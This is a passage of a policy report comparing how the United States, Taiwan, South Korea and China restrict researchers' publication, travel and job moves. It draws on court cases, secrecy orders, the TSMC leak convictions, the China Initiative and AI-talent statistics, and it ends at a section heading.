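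A prior restraint is a government ban on speech or publication before it happens. American courts start with a heavy presumption that such a ban is unconstitutional. In 1931 the Supreme Court recognised a narrow exception for matters such as the location of troops in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The test that Warren took from two of the justices in that case allows a ban only to prevent grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country.

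Warren found that the hydrogen-bomb article met this test, but the harm was hardly immediate, since a country that read the article would still have needed years to build the weapon. A paper on a dangerous AI method would raise the same difficulty, because somebody would usually have to train and misuse a model before any harm occurred.

Warren's ruling does not bind other courts because he was a trial judge. The injunction was a temporary measure before a trial that never took place, and the appeals court ended the case without deciding whether he had been right. Government lawyers can still cite the opinion for its reasoning.

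They would also lack the statute Warren mainly relied on, because AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. Warren thought the injunction was justified even without the statute, but a government would be unwise to depend on that. Restricting software would face a further obstacle, because two appeals courts treated source code as speech protected by the First Amendment in encryption cases, *Bernstein* (1999), a ruling the court later withdrew, and *Junger* (2000).

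### Secrecy orders on inventions

The US government can silence some private inventors without going to court first. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the patent office to issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security. The office must also withhold both the patent and the application from publication. The inventor may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). Orders last a year, but the government can renew them.

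At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. The Navy requested 168 of the new orders and the Air Force 113. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gives a newer total of 6,543, but the video is a less authoritative source.

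Most orders cover inventions the government helped fund, so the totals exaggerate its control over private research. In the 2018 fiscal year, 43 of the 85 new orders were imposed on private inventors. The video gives a figure of 18 such orders for 2025. The Federation of American Scientists considers orders on private inventors constitutionally suspect because they restrain the speech of private citizens. It also says the government has not released its current criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the orders concern AI.

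AI researchers can easily avoid the system because it applies to patent applications, and a laboratory can publish a training method in a paper or keep it as a trade secret without filing one.

### Promises not to publish

People who want access to government secrets often have to give up part of their freedom to publish. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed an agreement not to publish anything about the agency "without specific prior approval", the same wording Agee had signed. But Snepp published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review.

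In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced Snepp's agreement and awarded the government his profits from the book, although the government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. A year later, in Agee's case, the Court repeated that the government has a "compelling interest" in protecting both secret information and the appearance of confidentiality.

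Snepp's case gives the government a strong way to control what AI researchers publish, but only if they have signed a secrecy agreement. An engineer at a private company who takes a security clearance to work on a classified model accepts official review of related writing, while a colleague without a clearance does not.

### When cryptographers sent papers to the NSA

Cryptographers tried a system of review that did not rely on contracts or court orders. In the late 1970s, university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods, which worried the National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes breaking foreign codes. In 1978 the patent office put a secrecy order on a device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, but protests followed and the office withdrew the order within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise with the universities.

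The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group drawn mainly from universities and from societies for computing, engineering and mathematics. Its members included Davida, Martin Hellman (a co-inventor of public-key cryptography) and the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 the group recommended a trial in which authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and an advisory committee could consider disputes, but authors would remain free to publish. Only Davida dissented, objecting to any such restraint on research.

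Some researchers and companies sent papers to the NSA, which seems to have asked for few changes. Others never took part. The system depended on a small community that trusted the agency enough to cooperate, and it faded as cryptography grew into an international field with commercial uses. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox on new ciphers, and the company held it back. John Gilmore, a programmer who favoured open publication, obtained a copy and posted it online.

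A voluntary system for AI papers would probably work best while a few laboratories do most of the sensitive research and agree with the government about the danger. It would do little to stop an author who disagrees from publishing.

### Chinese measures under American law

The table compares the main Chinese measures with what the US government would need in order to impose something similar. "Individual evidence" means evidence about a particular person's conduct or a particular paper. "Constitutional change" means an amendment or a Supreme Court decision that overrules precedent. Several entries are predictions, because no court has considered such measures for AI.

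| Chinese measure | What the United States would need | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on foreign trips and contacts | Consent by contract, or a statute for people who have not agreed | People with security clearances already accept reporting duties |
| Travel approval for listed researchers at private firms | Consent by contract; otherwise a statute and individual evidence | A person's importance to the country is not harmful conduct |
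| Travel approval for their spouses and children | Constitutional change | Relatives have neither agreed to limits nor done anything dangerous |
| Exit ban to protect technological security | Individual evidence | Officials can already revoke a passport over likely serious damage |
| Secrecy review of papers by staff with access to secrets | Consent by contract | Courts enforce such agreements |
| Central approval of all papers on one subject, as with COVID-19 | Consent by contract for government staff; constitutional change for private researchers | General review before publication is a prior restraint |
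| Refusal to let a private researcher publish a particular paper | Individual evidence, and preferably a statute | The government must show grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm |
| Duty on companies to report software flaws within two days | A statute | The duty regulates products and does not forbid publication |
| Ban on publishing details of unfixed flaws | Consent by contract; otherwise probably constitutional change | A general ban would cover many disclosures that do no serious harm |

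The entry on listed researchers is the least certain. Judges might accept a narrow law from Congress that covered people with proven access to exceptionally dangerous methods and gave each of them reasons and a quick hearing. Judges have usually deferred to the government on foreign travel when it could point to a specific danger. The government would find it much harder to defend a secret list with no appeal.

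The US government could use contracts to restrict researchers more than the table suggests. If it moved the most advanced AI work into a classified programme, it could require researchers to report travel and submit papers for review as a condition of employment, without a new statute. Researchers who refused would lose access to the programme but could still work elsewhere, and the government would need other powers, such as its deemed-export rules, to stop them from sharing what they already knew.

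## Taiwan's and South Korea's limits on engineers with sensitive knowledge

Taiwan requires some researchers to get official permission before they visit mainland China, and its immigration agency has a list of their names. South Korea lets technology companies use contracts to bar key engineers from joining foreign competitors, and in some cases lets them see records of those engineers' trips abroad. Both are democracies with large chip industries, and both acted largely because Chinese companies were hiring their engineers. Democracies can therefore restrict specialists' movement, but these two have done it narrowly, and Taiwan relies on criminal prosecution for much of its protection of secrets.

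### Permission to visit China

Article 9 of Taiwan's law on relations with mainland China restricts travel there. In May 2022 legislators extended it to people who work on "national core key technologies" with substantial government funding. These people need approval to travel to China while they do the work and for three years after they leave or the funding ends. A panel from the Interior Ministry, the National Security Bureau, the Justice Ministry, the Mainland Affairs Council (which handles relations with China) and other agencies decides whether to grant it. The change took effect on 28 April 2023 and also covers transit through China, according to Chung and Chin (2023).

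Anyone who travels without approval faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, or about $70,000 to $360,000 at 2021 exchange rates. Even the minimum is about five times the highest personal fine under China's Order No. 837. Covered travellers must also report to their employer or funder when they return. But the only penalty is a fine, and Article 9 includes nothing about stopping anyone at the airport.

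Under rules from the National Science and Technology Council, Taiwan's science ministry, the travel restrictions cover a research project only if it concerns a technology on the cabinet's published list and gets more than half of its budget from the government. An engineer at the chipmaker TSMC who develops a new process entirely with the company's money can therefore visit Shanghai without government approval.

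Funding agencies have three months after each change to the list to check their projects. For a project that may be covered, the agency convenes at least five experts and officials and invites the project leader to explain the work. If the group decides that the project involves a core technology, the organisation running it identifies the leader and everyone who knows the project's technical secrets. The funding agency then sends their names to the immigration agency and notifies each person.

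The list has grown quickly. The first version, published on 5 December 2023, had 22 items in fields such as defence, space, agriculture, semiconductors and information security, according to Mao, Yu and Tien (2026), in *Investing In... 2026*. By then the travel rule had been in force for seven months with no list to apply it to. Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026) reports that the cabinet added ten items at the end of 2024 and expanded the list to 42 in February 2026. The cabinet only has to send the list to the legislature for the record, so each addition can bring more researchers under the travel rule without a new vote.

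After a major incident, or when exchanges with China cause serious harm, Article 9 also lets the cabinet ban or restrict travel to the mainland by all Taiwanese for a set period. The legislature must agree, but if it is in session and does not vote within a month, the law counts that as consent. In urgent cases, the legislature can approve the measure afterwards.

In December 2025 Taiwan's cabinet approved a draft amendment that would also require legislators and junior civil servants who do no classified work to seek permission, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The draft was about officials, and the clause on core technology in Article 9 was unchanged as of January 2026.

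The rule is easy to get around. A listed engineer can fly to Tokyo or Singapore to meet a Chinese employer. The rule probably does not cover Hong Kong either, since Article 9 mentions only the mainland, while Taiwan's law on economic espionage lists Hong Kong and Macau separately. A fine may not deter someone who is moving to China for good and leaving little property behind.

### Prison for leaking core technology

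The criminal law covers many of the engineers whom the travel rule misses. In May 2022 legislators also added two offences to the National Security Act. One is stealing, copying or leaking trade secrets in a core technology on behalf of a foreign country, China, Hong Kong, Macau or an organisation that one of them controls. The other is stealing, copying or leaking such secrets for use outside Taiwan, whether or not the person acts for a foreign organisation.

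The first offence carries 5 to 12 years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million, according to TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022). Neither offence could apply until the list was published. They took effect only in December 2023, according to Chung's *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison*.

The first convictions involved Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking equipment. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese business. From late 2023 to the first half of 2025, Chen repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC for confidential information, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Prosecutors said the group photographed and copied secrets about etching equipment for TSMC's 2-nanometre process so that Tokyo Electron could improve its machines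 and sell more of them.

TSMC found the leak itself and reported it on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors began searches and interviews on 25 July and got court approval to hold three suspects incommunicado. On 27 April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years. Prosecutors had asked for 14, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Cracks Down on TSMC Tech Leak*. Bruyas's *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (2026) reports that the court sent four engineers to prison in all.

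On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected appeals by Chen and by another former TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, who had been sentenced to six years (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*). The case took just over a year from TSMC's report to the final judgment. It also led to the first indictment of a company under the National Security Act for leaking such secrets, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

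The travel rule would not have helped, because the engineers could pass on the secrets without leaving Taiwan. TSMC's internal monitoring caught the leak, and the state acted only after the company reported it. A company that fears bad publicity or has weaker monitoring might never report a leak.

Ten days before the Supreme Court's ruling, prosecutors announced Taiwan's first case about passing core technology to China. They indicted four former TSMC employees for allegedly stealing confidential chip technology to transfer it there, according to *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Charlene Chen, DIGITIMES, 2026). *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) describes one of them as a former executive. No verdict appears to have followed by early December.

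### Engineers who left, and some who did not need to

Taiwan tightened its rules after Hestia Power, a chip design company backed partly by Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, unexpectedly closed in February 2021 and key technology and staff moved to a company called Shanghai Hestia Power. DIGITIMES reports that this prompted several agencies to seek stronger controls. Under today's rules, Hestia staff would need permission to visit Shanghai if they worked on projects funded mainly by the government, but not if they worked on privately funded projects.

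Other engineers worked in Taiwan for Chinese companies. In 2022 the Mainland Affairs Council said that Chinese-funded firms often posed as Hong Kong or other foreign businesses to poach staff or steal technology (Taipei Times, 2022). The Taiwan High Court's criminal judgment *臺灣高等法院刑事判決 114年度上易字第899號* shows how this can work. Sun Fengwen, who controlled a Beijing chip company, wanted it to design chips in Taiwan, where mainland companies may not invest in chip design. In January 2015 Sun used a Cayman Islands company to pay NT$330 million for a unit that made chips for television set-top boxes.

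In February 2026, eleven years after the purchase, the court sentenced Lu Chih-yung to eight months in prison for taking part in the illegal business. Sun was still a fugitive. No limit on travel could have stopped the engineers' work from reaching Beijing.

These cases don't show how many engineers left, because prosecutions cover only people who were caught. An engineer who moves to China legally with no stolen files appears in none of them. If the allegations are true, the China-linked indictment suggests that long sentences have not ended attempts to pass on secrets.

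### South Korea's contracts and travel records

Under South Korea's 2006 industrial-technology protection law, the government designates "national core technologies", whose loss abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. Owners need approval to export those developed with state research money and must report exports of the others in advance. *경제안보 관련 법률들의 헌법적 근거와 한계* (2026), an article in a South Korean Justice Ministry journal, says that no other country has a law of this type.

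The law also punishes people who leak industrial technology they have a duty to keep secret. Prosecutors once had to prove that the person sought improper gain or meant to harm the owner. Since April 2023 they have only had to prove that the person acted knowingly, as the law firm Shin & Kim (2023) explains. This makes it easier to convict a departing engineer who passes on technical knowledge, even if the motive is unclear.

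A second law, South Korea's strategic-industries act of 2022, deals more directly with people. Under Article 14, a company that holds a designated strategic technology can ask the industry minister to designate particular jobs or employees as "specialized personnel". A committee chaired by the prime minister considers the request.

The company can then sign a contract with a designated engineer that restricts them from moving to the same type of business abroad for a stated period. The contract can also require the engineer to keep secrets and to report new jobs to the company after leaving. It can cover any foreign competitor, not only Chinese ones. Japan's trade agency, JETRO, commissioned a briefing by the law firm Kim & Chang (2023) on the legal issues for a Japanese chip engineer who leaves a South Korean company for one in Japan.

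The company starts the process of designating an engineer, and Article 14 does not require the engineer's consent. The limit on changing jobs does require it, because that limit comes from a contract. However, companies must make agreements about job changes and confidentiality with staff who handle strategic technology, so an engineer who wants to keep working on that technology may find it hard to refuse.

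A company can ask the industry minister for a designated engineer's entry and exit records if the engineer agrees. It can also ask without the engineer's consent if there is serious concern that strategic technology will leak abroad, or good reason to suspect that the engineer has broken the contract's terms on secrecy or changing jobs, or has stolen or leaked the technology. The Justice Ministry must normally supply the records. A company could therefore learn that an engineer had made four trips to China in a year, but it could not stop the engineer from going again.

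South Korea restricts foreigners more directly in classified research. They can generally join a government-funded project that needs security protection only if Koreans alone would struggle to achieve its aims.

The Justice Ministry journal's 2026 article still describes Article 14 as current law. There appear to be no public figures on how many engineers the minister has designated or how often companies have asked for those engineers' travel records, so it is impossible to tell whether Article 14 is used much or has kept anyone in South Korea.

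### Too weak for some critics, too intrusive for others

In August 2021, the Mainland Affairs Council said the draft travel rule was meant to protect Taiwan's economic competitiveness and would focus on people at companies with government subsidies (Taipei Times, 2021). In October, the Economic Democracy Union, a civic group, said the proposed limits would not do enough to stop the theft of trade secrets and wanted them to cover more people (Taipei Times, 2021). Legislators kept the state-funding condition.

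The union was right about the gap, but the government's position is still defensible because public funding gives the state a reason to impose conditions that it lacks when a company pays for its own research. Researchers can also know the conditions before they join a project. This second reason is weaker when the cabinet adds a technology to the list later, because funding agencies must then review projects that are already under way or ended less than three years ago.

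KED Global's *S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks* (2022) reported that the industry ministry would create a roster of engineers in core industries and monitor their trips, to discourage Chinese companies from poaching them and to contain leaks. South Korean critics said this could come at the expense of engineers' privacy. The powers in Article 14 are milder than those reported, because a company has to request the records and needs one of the legal grounds. But "serious concern" is a loose test, and Article 14 does not require anyone to tell the engineer about a request.

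The Justice Ministry journal's article accepts limits on moving to foreign competitors because South Korean law already allows similar limits on moving to domestic ones. It warns that much longer limits for people going abroad might violate the right to equal treatment. It also says officials must handle requests for travel records carefully to avoid infringing the constitutional freedom to leave the country. Under South Korea's constitution, a restriction on a basic right needs a statute and a legitimate purpose, must do no more harm than necessary, and must leave the core of the right intact.

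### How the limits differ from China's

The table compares Taiwan's and South Korea's main limits with the travel approvals reported at Chinese AI companies and the technology clause of Order No. 841.

| | Taiwan's travel rule | South Korea's Article 14 | China's reported travel approvals | Order No. 841, technology clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | People on mainly state-funded projects in listed technologies | Engineers designated at their company's request | People whom officials judge important to the country, and some relatives | People who have broken export or technology rules |
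| What it limits | Visits to mainland China | Jobs with foreign competitors | Trips abroad | Leaving China |
| How long | The project and three years afterwards | The period in the contract | Unknown | No limit stated |
| What the person is told | That they are on the register | The contract's terms, but not necessarily a request for travel records | That they need approval | Written reasons, with exceptions |
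| Consequence | Refusal of permission; a fine for going anyway | Breach of contract; the company may see travel records | Refusal of permission; penalties unknown | Border officers stop the person |

For a researcher's career, the most important feature of Taiwan's rule is that it restricts travel only to China. A Taiwanese scientist on the register can attend conferences in Vancouver or Seoul, collaborate with Americans and take a job in Tokyo, provided they take no protected secrets with them. The rule also doesn't restrict spouses and children because of a relative's work. The three-year limit after leaving the sensitive job makes the burden predictable, and technical knowledge in fast-moving fields loses much of its value in that time.

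Compensation is the weakest safeguard in both democracies. Article 9 gives Taiwanese researchers no compensation for the trips or job offers they give up. South Korea's government must plan support for designated engineers' careers and long service, and may pay part of the cost. These engineers' contracts can include allowances and welfare benefits, but Article 14 doesn't require a company to pay them for turning down a foreign job.

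Taiwan's courts constrain criminal cases more than travel decisions. Prosecutors needed judges' approval to detain the TSMC suspects and then had to prove the charges. For travel, Article 9 sets no test for when the panel may refuse a trip and does not require it to give reasons. A researcher who wanted to challenge a refusal would have to use Taiwan's ordinary administrative appeals system.

Public debate slowed Taiwan's travel rule. Officials were drafting it by August 2021, but it didn't take effect until April 2023 and had no technology list until December 2023. During those 28 months, newspapers reported the proposed fines and civic groups attacked the draft. China extended its travel approval requirement to AI staff at private companies without publishing a rule, and the public learned of it from anonymous sources.

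Taiwan's law is public, but figures on applications, approvals and refusals under the rule for core technologies do not appear to be. A Taiwanese researcher invited to Shanghai therefore cannot tell whether the panel usually approves applications.

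## What the controls have achieved and what they have cost

Most of China's travel controls are too new and too secret for anyone to estimate their effects. Bloomberg reported the approvals at private AI firms only in May 2026, and Order No. 841 took effect in September. A proper estimate would compare listed researchers with similar unlisted ones, but outsiders don't know who is listed. The best data on where AI researchers work stop in 2025. Much more is known about an American campaign against Chinese espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and frightened many scientists of Chinese origin.

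### Where elite AI researchers work

More elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, according to Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026). China's share rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while the United States' share fell from 46% to 34%.

An "elite" researcher here is one who had a paper accepted at NeurIPS. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these authors, according to Phoenix's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma. The career histories came from OpenReview, where authors submit papers and describe their own careers (Stan, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, 2026). AI tools processed the histories and people checked the results. The 2022 figures are less precise because they came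 from a much smaller sample.

The definition leaves out anyone whose employer keeps their work secret. Google was the largest workplace in 2022, and Peking University had replaced it by 2025. The shift may be real, or American companies may now publish less of their work, in which case the study understates the American share.

Exit controls are a poor explanation for China's lead, mainly because NeurIPS accepted these papers in 2025, before officials reportedly extended travel-approval requirements to private firms. The controls reported by then were the holding of employees' passports at DeepSeek, which affected at most a few hundred people, and advice to avoid the United States.

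By a rough estimate, only about half of the change could have come from keeping people in the country. In 2022, 46% of the researchers had taken their first degree in China, and 57% of those graduates worked there, which comes to 26% of the whole sample. By 2025, Chinese graduates made up 57% of the sample and 69% of them worked in China, or 39% of the whole. If the proportion working in China had stayed at 57%, the result would have been about 32%. Roughly half of the rise therefore came from the larger share of Chinese graduates in the sample, which border controls could not have caused.

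Ma and Yang offer two likely reasons for the other half. China's AI industry has more jobs for graduates, and American visa restrictions have made it harder for them to leave, particularly for graduate students in science and engineering.

Half of the researchers at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to a separate count by The Economist cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) cites a study by Stanford and the Hoover Institution, which found that China also now produces researchers who work on leading models and have never trained, worked or published abroad. Some of them may have wanted to leave, but a good job at home is enough to explain why many stayed.

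### The thirty-to-one ratio

China has had much less success in recruiting foreigners. In October 2026 the New York Times described China's new visa for scientists and generous research grants, while the Trump administration was making it harder for American companies to hire foreign researchers. The Straits Times' reprint of the article, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), says that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had "made the opposite journey".

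The Carnegie study found 30 people of Chinese origin working in the United States for every one of American origin working in China. Origin means the country of the first degree, so the ratio compares where people were working in 2025, whenever they moved. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) attributes the figure to the study, but words it as though one researcher had moved to China in a single year for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States.

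The ratio also leaves out people who went home, such as a researcher who studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate at Stanford and returned to Beijing. In the study's retention figure, that researcher counts as someone China kept.

The ratio depends on a very small number of researchers in China with American first degrees. About 1,800 people in the sample had Chinese first degrees and worked outside China. Even if all of them worked in the United States, the ratio would imply only about 60 researchers in China with American first degrees, some of whom may be Chinese citizens who studied abroad. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1, but that sample was much smaller, so a few people could have changed the ratio substantially.

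The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* puts the national shares at 40.6% for China and 34.2% for the United States. Combined with the study's retention rates, these shares imply that about two-thirds of the elite researchers in the United States took their first degree in another country, compared with at most about 5% in China.

China was recruiting few foreigners before the new travel controls, so the controls can't be what originally kept recruitment low. They may still affect whether Chinese scientists abroad return, since the researchers China most wants to recruit might also be listed under the controls. Any such effect would take time to appear. IANS reports that the effects of recent American visa and funding changes may also take time to show, because many people in the data chose where to study or work years earlier.

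### Moves between Chinese companies

An exit ban doesn't stop an engineer from joining a Chinese competitor. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's leading internet companies in about a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, ByteDance's main model-building team, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. The numbers come from Chinese trade media and are probably rough.

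Researchers who move between Chinese companies spread methods among them, which may suit a government that wants the whole industry to advance. But a government trying to contain a dangerous method would have a problem, because each researcher who leaves can give another laboratory the knowledge to use it.

The controls may not be the reason DeepSeek has kept most of its core staff. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews said that departures had been rare there until one person recently left to start a business, but said the same of Moonshot, where there are no reports of passport custody. Pay may also persuade people to stay. Core specialists at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Seed with three to five years' experience routinely receive at least 10 million yuan a year, or about $1.4 million, in cash and shares. A rival would reportedly have to offer twice that to hire a senior DeepSeek researcher.

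High pay also supports Ma and Yang's first explanation. If the controls had left engineers with nowhere else to work, employers could have held wages down, but they have been bidding wages up.

### Founders, contacts and leaks

The Manus case gave Chinese founders a reason to move abroad earlier, before they have technology that officials want to keep. It also gave foreign buyers a reason to avoid companies with staff in China. A few well-known founders have stayed. Lin Junyang, the former technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, set up a company in Shanghai, and a former ByteDance executive raised hundreds of millions of dollars for a start-up from investors including HongShan and IDG Capital. These cases show that founders can still do well in China, but not whether others have quietly decided to leave.

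Contacts are harder to count than companies. Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects famous researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li says "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning the practical knowledge people pick up by working together. China's reported list may have the opposite effect, since it selects people for their importance. American visa rules limit students and Chinese approvals limit senior staff, so both groups could lose contact with foreign colleagues.

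Refusing a trip might prevent a leak, but nobody would see that it had. The known cases, such as the TSMC convictions and the alleged transfer of user data to Anthropic, mostly involved routes other than travel.

### The China Initiative in court

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in autumn 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. It did not ban scientists from travelling, but they could face criminal charges over ties to Chinese institutions that universities had often encouraged. Many of the academic cases concerned a failure to disclose such ties in federal grant applications.

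*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2022 the initiative had led to open investigations of about 150 academic scientists and criminal charges against about two dozen. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was the best-known defendant. After Chen was arrested in January 2021, Chen's laboratory closed and the research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

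Accounts of the other outcomes are less reliable. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* says most of the cases against scientists of Chinese descent ended in acquittals or hung juries. That leaves out cases like Chen's, which never reached a jury. A full count would also need to include guilty pleas.

*The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) found very little evidence that anyone had transferred trade secrets to China prematurely. Thorp edits the *Science* journals and wanted the initiative closed, but a programme against espionage should have been able to produce better evidence. The initiative may have deterred some theft, which would not show up in court records.

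The Justice Department announced the end of the initiative on 23 February 2022, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Physics World reports that the department cited "perceptions that it unfairly painted Chinese Americans" and US residents of Chinese origin as disloyal. The department dropped the name but kept pursuing threats from foreign states.

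### Fear and departures

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 65% worried about working with colleagues in China. Sixty-one percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form.

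These percentages are probably too high for the whole population, because Chinese-American associations passed the survey to their members and people who felt the initiative had harmed them were more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also found that 83% of respondents had been insulted outside work in the previous year, which made people more likely to consider leaving. The survey took place during a pandemic that had increased hostility to Chinese people, so the Justice Department was not the only cause of the fear.

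Thinking about leaving is also much easier than doing it. Xie and colleagues used authors' surnames and the addresses on their papers to count scientists of Chinese origin who began publishing in the United States and later left the country. Stanford SCCEI's summary, *Reverse Brain Drain?*, reports that in the version of the study published in 2023, departures to all countries rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. It puts the increase after 2018 at 75%. By 2021 two-thirds of those who left were going to mainland China or Hong Kong, up from 48% in 2010.

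The 75% figure makes the initiative's effect look clearer than it is, because departures were already rising quickly. The 2022 version lists 370 scientists moving to China in 2010, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. If the number had kept growing at the same percentage rate as before the initiative, about 1,580 would have moved in 2021, more than actually did. If it had kept growing by the same number of people each year, about 1,320 would have moved. Whether the initiative sped up moves to China therefore depends on which trend would have continued without it.

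In engineering and computer science, the category that includes AI, 298 scientists moved to China in 2021. The same two methods predict about 280 and 240, so the initiative may have added a few dozen departures that year. The pandemic made moving harder in 2020 and 2021 and may have hidden some of the effect. A few dozen is small compared with the thousands of scientists of Chinese origin in the United States, but a single departure can matter a lot. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at UCLA, announced a return to China in 2019 and later led Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

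*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) offers weaker evidence of damage. It examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States and found that about half had entered American academia after 2018. The paper treats this as a sign that established professors had left. But it also reports that the group had been growing by around 10% a year. At that rate, a group doubles in a little over seven years, so about half of its members would be that new even if nobody had left.

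The United States kept its Chinese AI researchers. Between 2022 and 2025 the share of elite researchers in the United States whose first degree was from China rose by four percentage points, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, likewise describe an enduring American strength "built on Chinese talent". Fear among these scientists is therefore more damaging to the United States, since they do so much of its AI research.

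### Funding and research output

Scientists who stayed in the United States were also harmed, and the evidence for this is stronger because the studies use comparison groups. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) examined a parallel effort by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. From 2018 the NIH asked universities to investigate scientists who might have hidden foreign support. By July 2021 disclosed cases involved at least 214 scientists, and 90% concerned China.

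Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 life scientists who had co-written papers with researchers in China to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. After 2018, the first group published about 2% fewer papers and received about 10% fewer citations than expected from the second group's record. The gap began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and Chinese collaboration. China's pandemic restrictions could still explain part of the later decline. In interviews, several scientists said they had become less willing to start projects with colleagues in China.

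The effect on funding seems to have been larger. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had collaborated elsewhere. After 2019 the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year. Agencies may have rejected them more often, or they may have applied less, as many in Xie's survey said they wanted to.

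By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese collaborators were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. Some of those who stopped may have taken jobs in industry, so the difference does not show how many careers were ruined. Many scientists changed subjects instead, and those who did lost less money on average. But changing subjects did not protect scientists of Asian descent, younger scientists or people in sensitive fields such as electronics hardware.

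These studies measure the effects of broad tension between the two countries and cannot distinguish the China Initiative's impact from that of the NIH investigations, visa rules and the pandemic. They also cover science in general, with little on AI alone. But *Pandora's Box* reports that the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues.

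The table sets these findings beside the effects of the other main controls.

| Measure | Intended effect | Observed effect | Cost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's travel approvals and passport custody at AI firms | Keep know-how in China | None measured; DeepSeek has lost few core staff, but so has Moonshot | Lost trips and contacts, uncounted | Very weak: anonymous press sources and one recruiter |
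| Exit ban on Manus's founders | Probably to help reverse the sale to Meta | Meta gave up the company | Founders reportedly unable to leave China for about five months or more | Good on the sale, weak on the ban |
| Order No. 841's technology clause | Deter unlawful technology transfers | No publicly named case | Uncertainty for researchers who travel | Strong on the text, none on effects |
| China's rule on software flaws | Give the state early knowledge of flaws | Far fewer flaws in a public database | Less warning for users | Moderate: a clear fall with several possible causes |
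| US China Initiative | Stop economic espionage | About two dozen academic scientists charged; few signs of stolen secrets | Fear, avoided grants and perhaps more departures | Good on charges, weak on departures |
| NIH investigations | Uncover hidden foreign support | At least 214 scientists investigated | About 10% fewer citations for scientists with Chinese collaborators | Fairly good, but the pandemic overlaps |
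| US-persons rule on chips | Deny China expert help | Toolmakers quickly withdrew staff | Americans at Chinese chip firms had to reconsider their jobs | Good on withdrawals, weak on the effect on China's chips |
| US order on Anthropic's models | Keep risky abilities from foreign users | Both models went offline for everyone | Customers worldwide lost access for days or weeks | Good on events, poor on the security benefit |
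| Taiwan's travel rule | Keep state-funded core technology from China | Unknown | Fewer opportunities in China | Strong on the text, none on effects |
| South Korea's Article 14 | Keep engineers from foreign competitors | Unknown | Fewer job choices and less privacy | Strong on the text, none on effects |

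## Testing the argument that authoritarian states can enforce AI limits better

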